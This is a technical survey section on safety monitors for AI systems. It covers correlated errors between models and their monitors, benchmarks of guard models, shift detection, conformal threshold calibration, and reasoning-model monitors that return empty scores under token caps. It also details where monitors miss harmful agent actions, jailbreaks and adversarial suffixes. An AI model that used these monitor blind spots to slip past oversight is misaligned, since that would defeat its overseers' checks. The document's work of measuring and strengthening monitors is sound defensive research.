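Models also give higher marks to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. For every judge, marks rose with similarity, even after accounting for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama-3.1-70B had scored 10 points higher on the multiple-choice version.

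Better models can make a system safer even if their failures become more correlated. Suppose a model and its monitor each fail 20% of the time, with a correlation of r = 0.3 between their failures, and a later pair each fail 5% of the time with r = 0.6. Joint failures fall from 8.8% to 3.1%. But the share of the model's failures that the monitor misses rises from 44% to 62%, so the monitor contributes less to the improvement than one would expect from its own error rate.

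None of these studies measured the correlation between a model's own harmful behaviour and its monitor's misses. A model can help with a request even if it would correctly label that request as harmful, so r could be lower in this case than between two models answering the same question.

### Choosing a different kind of monitor

Using a monitor from another company may only slightly reduce the errors it shares with the system it guards. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. They used both the models' answers and linear probes on their activations. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, but shared errors only fell from 9.8% of false claims within families to 8.9% across them. With another type, shared errors were slightly more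 common across families.

The benefit is so small because, in families with more than one model, about half of the shared errors came from the formula's pq term, which changing families does not reduce. Probes shared fewer errors than the models' answers did (9.1% versus 13.3% when both were set to accept the same number of claims), but almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

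*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested monitors for AI agents on 560 actions that they should have blocked, such as leaking a password. Two Claude models each missed 10.5% of these. If their errors were independent, they would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but they did so in 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing models from different vendors hardly helped. If referring an action to a human counts as a miss, GPT-5.5 and the smaller Claude model missed the same action in 5.5% of cases, compared with the 1.3% expected if their errors were independent.

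Pairing one of the Claude models with a set of 174 text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but the rules and the model both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. The sample was too small to establish that they were independent.

The rules also handled a shift poorly. They missed 52.9% of 87 actions from a separate collection, which covered areas such as cloud services that the rules didn't target, compared with about 6% on the other two collections. Yang's rules came from a project that had tuned or patched them using those other two collections, so the 6% understates how often they miss unfamiliar actions. Adding rules for cloud services reduced misses overall, but caught none of the actions that any combination of three language models had missed.

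Measured similarity between models may predict shared errors better than the vendor's name does. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of responses from 38 models to measure how much structure they shared beyond their length and mix of characters. On all ten benchmarks, models whose responses shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers, though the relationship was modest. Groups of five models chosen for low similarity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. This gain is useful but much smaller than independent errors would provide.

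### Unequal service from one threshold

Overall error rates also don't show who bears the errors. Imagine a monitor with one threshold for three groups of users, with harm equally common in each. Harmless messages from group B score unusually high, perhaps because of a dialect, and harmful messages in group C's language score unusually low:

| Group | Share of messages | False alarms | Misses | Precision |
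|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1% | 10% | 0.9% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 4% | 0.2% |
| C | 10% | 0.2% | 60% | 2.0% |
| All | 100% | 1.3% | 14.4% | 0.6% |

Group B sends a tenth of the messages but receives 38% of the false alarms, and group C has a tenth of the harm but 42% of the misses. These differences barely show in the bottom row, which looks only slightly worse than the row for group A. Precision is highest for group C, so someone who judged the monitor by whether its alarms were real would think it served this group best. Real guard models come close to group C's situation in some languages, such as Hindi written in Latin letters.

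The two errors can also hurt different people. A false alarm blocks the person who wrote the message, while a missed threat or insult reaches the person it was aimed at. Lowering the threshold for everyone would protect more of group C's readers but block more of group B's writers.

Equal error rates wouldn't make the alarms equally reliable either. If a monitor catches 90% of harmful messages and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones in every group, its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is 8.3% in a group where one message in 1,000 is harmful and 0.9% where one in 10,000 is. Unequal record-keeping can add to the problem. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence, argues that when authorities watch some groups more closely than others, the resulting data limit the precision that any classifier can reach.

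### Fourteen guard models compared

The choice of guard model can matter more than any of these effects. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 open models on 79,331 English samples, of which 43,393 counted as harmful. Recall, the share of harmful samples flagged, ranged from 84% to 16%. The table shows seven of the models, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published scores. The last column covers only the harmful samples that people had labelled:

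| Model | Parameters | Recall | False alarms | Recall, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 84.0% | 46% | 94.8% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 billion | 77.3% | 31% | 88.3% |
| DuoGuard | 0.5 billion | 63.6% | 24% | 83.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45.5% | 12% | 65.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 11% | 63.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 7% | 36.3% |
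| MetaHateBERT | 0.1 billion | 15.8% | 10% | 10.2% |

Model size barely predicted recall. The correlation between recall and the logarithm of size was 0.21, and the largest model had the second-lowest recall. The paper concludes that larger models are not safer. However, with only 14 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The models also differ in training data and policy, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer enlarged one of them.

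Much of the variation in recall comes from differences in the models' thresholds for labeling text harmful. Qwen3Guard ranks first only if its "controversial" label counts as harmful. Otherwise, its recall falls to 46.8% and it drops to tenth. Its 46% false-alarm rate would be unusable on ordinary traffic, although the harmless samples here are probably harder to classify than most because they all come from a collection built to study toxic text.

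Another weakness is that nearly three quarters of the harmful samples were labelled using an automatic toxicity score, averaged over a prompt and its continuation, while the guard models apparently received only the prompt. In some of their "misses", the harmful text may therefore have been in a continuation they were not given. On the human-labelled samples, which avoid this problem, 11 of the 14 models have higher recall than on the whole benchmark, but recall still ranges from 10% to 95%.

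Recall also varied by type of harm, from an average of 78% for suicide and self-harm to 43% for threats. EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, caught 92% of profanity but 19% of violence. MD-Judge, a guard model built on a language model, caught 43% of profanity and 99% of violence. A good monitor could therefore become a poor one if people began sending a different kind of harmful content, even if the language and style stayed the same.

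### For and against broad models as monitors

The best argument for using foundation models as monitors is that broad training prepares them for inputs that a narrow classifier never saw. *PreAct-Bench* offers a fairly well-matched comparison. Monitors see the early steps of a plan, each harmless in isolation, and must predict whether the plan will end in an unethical action, such as rigging university admissions. Qwen3-8B, a general model, had an F1 of 0.73, while Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model of the same size and family, had 0.22. Flagging every plan would score 0.67, so the guard model must have missed most of the unethical plans. Some larger general models did better than Qwen3-8B, such as Gemma3-27B (0.84) and GPT-5.4 (0.82), but others did worse, such as GPT-OSS-120B (0.46). People scored 0.91, after the researchers removed the weakest annotators.

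Qwen3Guard's specialised training in recognising openly harmful text doesn't seem to have carried over to hidden plans. General models also beat most guard models on African languages, and CLIP handles many more styles of image than older classifiers do. An operator can give a general model a new rule in plain words, whereas a narrow classifier would need new labelled examples. General models still need further checks before use. *PreAct-Bench* examined seven at a realistic rate of harm, and none both missed at most 25% of unethical plans and had a precision of at least 70%.

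The main argument against broad monitors is that the same broad training gives the model and its monitor similar blind spots. By the joint-failure formula, if the model and a broad monitor each fail 10% of the time and their failures have a correlation of r = 0.5, the monitor misses 55% of the model's failures. A narrow monitor that failed independently of the model would do better even if it missed half of them. With r = 0.25, the broad monitor misses only 32.5%, so a narrow monitor would have to miss less than that to do better.

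Yang's rules, which missed 52.9% of the unfamiliar actions, would do slightly better in the first comparison and clearly worse in the second. An operator therefore can't choose between the two kinds of monitor from their separate error rates, and needs to measure how many of the model's failures each one misses on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the budget allows both, the rules can still help a language-model monitor under a shift, since they would catch nearly half of what it missed if the two monitors' errors were independent.

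## Noticing a shift and recalibrating a monitor

Operators can watch a monitor's scores for signs of a shift. If recent scores are distributed differently from those collected when the monitor was calibrated, something about the messages has changed. Operators can't watch the miss rate directly because they seldom learn promptly which messages the monitor got wrong.

### Comparing recent messages with old ones

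A common check uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. The operator keeps a fixed reference sample of scores and a sliding window of the latest 100 or so. Let F_ref(x) be the share of reference scores at or below x, and F_new(x) the same share for the recent scores. Then

D = max_x |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are at or below 0.2, D is at least 0.3. Even without a shift, chance makes D larger than zero, so the operator first measures the range of D on unshifted traffic and sets the alarm level near the top of that range.

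Very different messages can get the same score, so comparing embeddings can reveal changes that don't show up in the scores. One measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), adds the average similarity between pairs of old messages to the average similarity between pairs of new ones, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new messages. The result is close to zero if both samples come from the same distribution.

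Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, used a simpler method to compare 1.6 million tweets that had contained emoticons with 359 tweets that mentioned chosen subjects. They plotted the tweets' embeddings along the two directions of greatest variation. The two sets separated visibly in five of six language models, although the tweets look alike to a reader. Vargas and colleagues call the method ad hoc because it produces a plot but no test statistic.

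### What a check without labels can't show

Some shifts are harmless. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed several hospital models over time. The match between predicted and actual risks changed for delirium and sepsis at some hospitals, but AUC stayed stable and the models remained as useful for decisions as before. An operator therefore can't assume that a change in the data means a change in performance. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether changes in intensive-care records give early warning of changes in a model's performance.

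The definition of harm can also change while the messages stay the same. If a company bans a kind of request that it used to allow, the monitor's scores don't change, but its miss rate rises immediately.

Checking overall scores can reveal a change in ordinary traffic or a flood of harmful messages, but not a failure on a rare harm. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor suddenly starts missing all of them. The other 9,999 scores are unchanged, so the true difference between the old and new score distributions is at most 0.0001, far below the alarm levels for D of around 0.2 to 0.3 in the classifier study described below.

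### Conformal calibration with 99 harmful cases

Labelled cases allow a stronger check. Conformal calibration uses them to choose a threshold with a limit on expected misses, without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. For a limit of 10%, an operator could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 harmful cases that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
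3. Set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, and raise an alarm for every score at or above it.

A new harmful case brings the total to 100. If it comes from the same source as the others and no scores are tied, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The monitor misses it only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, so the probability of a miss is 10%. *ConformalGuard* (2026) uses the same argument for an email filter, but calibrates on legitimate emails, which limits false alarms instead of misses.

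*CORA* (2026), a paper on agents that operate mobile phones, states the rule in a general form. With n calibration cases and a limit α, the threshold must satisfy

(calibration misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The threshold above misses nine of the 99 cases, so the left side is 10/100. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst outcome, in which the monitor misses the new case too. The formula requires at least nine harmful cases for a 10% limit and at least 99 for a 1% limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to any loss that only rises or only falls as the threshold moves.

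The proof requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) informally describes this as the calibration data being representative of the new scan. The guarantee here still holds if harm becomes more or less common, because the calibration uses only harmful cases, but it breaks if those cases start to look different.

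The 10% is also an average over possible calibration samples. For one particular set of 99 cases, the true miss rate could easily be from 5% to 17%. An operator who wants to be 95% sure that the rate is at most 10% would have to use the fifth-lowest score instead. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an existing method with this stricter, high-probability kind of guarantee, and the robot monitor of Podolinsky and colleagues has a similar guarantee for two error rates at once.

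Calibration can't make a monitor better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. In the made-up example with harmless scores from N(0,1) and harmful ones from N(2,1), a 10% miss rate requires a threshold of about 0.72, which causes false alarms on 24% of harmless cases.

### When new cases stop resembling the old

If the harmful scores in that example fall to N(1,1), the same threshold misses 39% of harmful cases. *ConformalGuard* shows that the error rate can rise to at most α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. Here ε is 0.38, so the limit is 48%, compared with the actual 39%. In practice, nobody knows ε for the harmful cases without labels.

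The harm from a real shift varies widely. *Conf-Guard* (2026) applied conformal calibration to guard models that detect jailbreaks spread over several messages. When the calibration conversations covered ten attack strategies and the test conversations covered only three different ones, the guarantee occasionally failed, but the method generally still worked.

The result was much worse in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), which tested models on network traffic from a different dataset. These models output a conformal prediction set, which lists every label that passes the calibrated limit and should include the true label at least 90% of the time. Two models still ranked the true label first for 77 to 78% of inputs, but their lists never contained it because their confidence no longer reached the old limit. The problem was clear even without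 labels, because 96% to 100% of the lists were empty, whereas at most 10% should be.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies the tools that language models call, found that violations under a frozen threshold increased with the size of the shift. It suggests estimating that size regularly and recalibrating when it nears the point where violations exceed the limit, because recalibrating after every small change makes the system less useful for no benefit.

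### Weighting old cases to match new traffic

New labels take time to collect, so an operator may want to reuse the old ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) does this by giving each calibration case a weight proportional to the density ratio

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p is the old distribution of inputs and q the new one. Cases that have become more common count for more.

Suppose that 90 of the 99 harmful cases are in English and nine in Hindi, and that each language now supplies half of the traffic. Each English case gets a weight of 0.55 and each Hindi case 5.5. The operator then looks for the score below which 10% of the total weight lies, instead of 10% of the cases. (The exact method also gives the new case a weight.)

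Weighting makes the threshold less certain, because a few cases now have most of the influence. A common formula for the effective sample size is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which gives about 33 here, so the 99 cases are worth about as much as 33 unweighted ones. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this loss of reliability. Some guarantees are even more pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which a small set of inputs has a ratio of 21, and any bound based on the largest ratio treats the whole calibration set as 21 times smaller.

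According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method also requires that the operator know the density ratio and that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. Weighting cannot help with a language that has no calibration cases.

Operators usually have to estimate the ratio of how likely an input is in the new data to how likely it was in the old data. They train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and convert its probabilities into odds, correcting for any difference in sample size. If the corrected odds that an old message is new are 3 to 1, the message gets a weight of 3. This goes wrong when the classifier separates the two samples perfectly, because its output then implies that none of the old cases resemble the new ones.

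### A test on four safety classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (June 2026, since revised), Leong tested score monitoring and weighted calibration on the classifiers Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two much smaller models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. A KS check compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first scores in the stream. Leong set the alarm level using 50 streams without a shift.

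The five kinds of shifted prompt were paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish (Singaporean English mixed with other languages), requests inside long conversations, real jailbreaks from public collections, and requests with computer-generated suffixes designed to fool a classifier. The table shows how many shifted prompts passed, on average, before the alarm:

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long conversations | Jailbreaks | Suffixes | False alarms per harmless stream |
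|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 | 8.0% |

All 800 streams triggered an alarm, but in 106 of them the alarm came before the shift or the matching harmless stream also triggered one, which leaves 694 valid detections (86.8%). The false-alarm rates are per stream of 500 prompts, so a service that handled a million messages a day in such streams would get roughly 40 to 190 false alarms daily.

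These delays are weak evidence of how quickly the check would detect a classifier getting worse. The prompts before the shift were all harmless and those after it were mostly harmful, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have jumped and set off an alarm. The test on long conversations was also flawed because the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful part from 200 of the 300 examples.

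When Leong mixed ordinary chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations into the harmless traffic, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold using a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. A reference sample should therefore come from real users, not from the classifier's training data.

In a simulation, the KS check needed about 20% of messages to change before it reliably raised an alarm. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a change in 4% of messages but took longer, about 930 messages. CUSUM's false alarm rate on mixed harmless traffic was 6.6% in one run and close to 100% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two. The MMD check on embeddings detected all 120 shifts it was tested on at the first opportunity and raised false alarms in 0 to 10% of windows.

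### Weighted calibration mostly failed

After an alarm, Leong's system reweighted the calibration cases to try to restore 90% coverage, the share of prompts whose true label is in the prediction set. The results for two of the three shifts tested were:

| Classifier | Before the shift | Jailbreaks: unweighted | Jailbreaks: weighted | Paraphrases: unweighted | Paraphrases: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
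| DeBERTa | 91% | 82.5% | 98.5% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% | 81% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 54% | 56% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69% | 76.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Weighting helped substantially only with DeBERTa. For the other three, the classifier that estimated the density ratio separated old prompts from new ones perfectly and gave every old prompt the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no weighting. The effective sample size was therefore 300 out of 300, which would normally look like a good sign.

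Part of the cause was that the estimator had only a few hundred prompts to learn from, while each prompt's embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers. Leong randomly split Text-Moderation's embeddings of harmless prompts into an "old" and a "new" set. The estimator reached 94% accuracy on the prompts it trained on by fitting chance differences between the sets, but its AUC on held-out prompts was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

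Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers solved the problem for jailbreaks, raising coverage to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong reports a 20.5-point gain for ShieldGemma, but 7.5 of those points came from ordinary weighting. With 128 numbers, the method failed again for both classifiers.

The experiment also fell outside the conditions the theory covers, because the calibration cases were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs. High coverage can also be misleading, because a prediction set that lists both "safe" and "unsafe" always contains the right answer. Leong did not measure how often that happened, so DeBERTa may have reached 98.5% coverage by leaving many cases undecided.

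### Monitors that run out of tokens

Leong found another failure in reasoning models, which write hidden notes before they answer. Operators often cap a model's output tokens, and the hidden notes count towards the cap. With a cap of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid safety score for any of 100 prompts. With 500 tokens, they returned valid scores for at least 99 prompts, and those scores perfectly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

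An empty answer produces no error message, so its effect depends on the software that reads it. Leong's program first recorded it as "unsafe", which made the models appear to flag everything. A program that recorded it as "safe" would let everything through.

Caps between these extremes may be more dangerous, because they can fail mainly on harmful prompts, and a test on ordinary traffic could miss this. The cap at which o3 answered half the time was 46 tokens for simple harmless prompts and 117 for harmful prompts with added suffixes. With a cap of 80, o3 would give a valid score for more than 99% of the harmless prompts, according to the fitted curve, but it gave one for only 13% of the harmful prompts.

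The harmful prompts were also longer and stranger than the harmless ones, so their length or strangeness, rather than their harmfulness, may have used up the tokens. The three models are no longer current, and the figures will differ for newer ones. Counting empty answers as failures and tracking how often they occur take almost no effort.

### Training methods help with some shifts

Recalibration accepts a monitor's errors and moves the threshold. Changing the training can reduce the errors themselves, though only for certain shifts. For *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. They divided subgroup shifts into four types and tested which part of a network to train on balanced data. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in points, compared with ordinary training:

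| Type of shift | Balance the training of the features | Balance the training of the final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A spurious cue stops matching the label | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| One class was rare in training | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| One group was rare in training | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| A group was missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For the first two types, as with CLIP, retraining only the final classifier often helps. On Waterbirds, one such method raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0%. But retraining the classifier can't supply features that the network never learned. On Living17, where the test images show kinds of animal missing from training, accuracy fell from 27.7% to 26.3%. A new dialect or camera is often closer to this last type. Including some examples of it in training may then help more than a cleverer method, as the experiments with small amounts of dialect text suggested.

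Most of these methods work best with group labels, such as the background of each bird photograph. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary class labels can substitute for them when choosing among versions of a model. Picking the version with the best accuracy on its worst class gave worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below the best possible choice. Picking by overall accuracy left it 15.0 points below, and 30.9 points below on the CheXpert X-rays.

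In plots of representative datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision in their worst class. A monitor for rare harms already raises far more false alarms than real ones, so the lower precision could cancel much of the benefit of higher worst-group accuracy.

### Health-record models over time

Hospital records are a natural test of distribution shift because treatments, patients and record-keeping change every year. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) pretrained a model, CLMBR, on the records of up to 1.8 million Stanford patients. It learned to predict the medical codes for a patient's next day from those of earlier days. They then froze the model and trained small classifiers on its embeddings to predict four outcomes. They compared these with classifiers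 trained on features recording which codes appeared in a patient's history and when.

Both kinds of model were trained on admissions from 2009 to 2012. On the tasks where performance clearly declined, AUC had fallen by 2017 to 2021 by an average of 3% with CLMBR and 7% with the simpler features. For admission to intensive care, the falls were 3.3% and 8.0%. For readmission within 30 days, CLMBR had the larger fall, 7.3% compared with 4.4% for the simpler features. Calibration results were also mixed, so a hospital with a fixed risk threshold might not see the benefit that AUC suggests.

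According to Guo and colleagues, earlier attempts to make clinical models robust over time, including those in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, had achieved little or nothing. Pretraining was therefore an advance, but *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (2025) found that the simpler count-based approach was still competitive with CLMBR and with a system of language models on eight prediction tasks.

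Other newer work combines data from several years. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a model built this way lost 2.64% of its performance after two years at a second hospital system, while one trained on a single year lost 11.5%. A third method declined the slowest, by 1.77% over eight years, but had the lowest worst-case performance from the start.

It is a mistake to choose a model just because it is the most accurate today. *Drift Happens* (2026) trained image classifiers on photographs up to a given year and tested them on later ones. Convolutional networks were the most accurate at first, but their accuracy fell by about 14 points, to about 79%, on later photographs. They had apparently relied on details such as hairstyles and clothing, which went out of date.

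### Labels and costs

| Remedy | Labels needed | Other costs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching scores or embeddings | None | A representative reference sample | Can't tell a harmless shift from a damaging one |
| Setting a new threshold | At least 9 new harmful cases for a 10% miss limit, 99 for 1% | Human review | Doesn't improve the ranking |
| Reweighting old cases | Old labels only | New unlabelled inputs and a small classifier | Density ratios are hard to estimate |
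| Retraining the final classifier on balanced data | Examples of every class, and ideally of every group | Little computation | Little help with rare or missing groups |
| Fine-tuning on matched inputs, as with tissue scans | Matched pairs, but no diagnoses | Moderate computation | Someone must know the source of variation |
| Broader pretraining | None for pretraining, some for the task | The most data and computation | Gains vary by task |

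A few hundred hand-labelled examples can be more useful than thousands labelled by a proxy such as emoticons. Vargas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 20,000 emoticon-labelled tweets and got 84.1% accuracy on hand-labelled ones. A linear classifier on the frozen model, trained on 300 hand-labelled tweets, was much faster to train and got 86.3%, although only 59 tweets were left to test it on. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* notes that recent health-record models need fewer labelled examples for a new task, which makes adapting them to a new hospital cheaper.

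Finding harmful messages may be the most laborious part of recalibrating a safety monitor. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about a million random messages to find 99. Reading only the messages that the monitor flagged takes far less work, but leaves out every harmful message it missed. Flagged messages all score above the old threshold, so recalibrating on them alone could only raise the threshold and cause more misses. Reviewers therefore also have to read some of the messages that the monitor let through.
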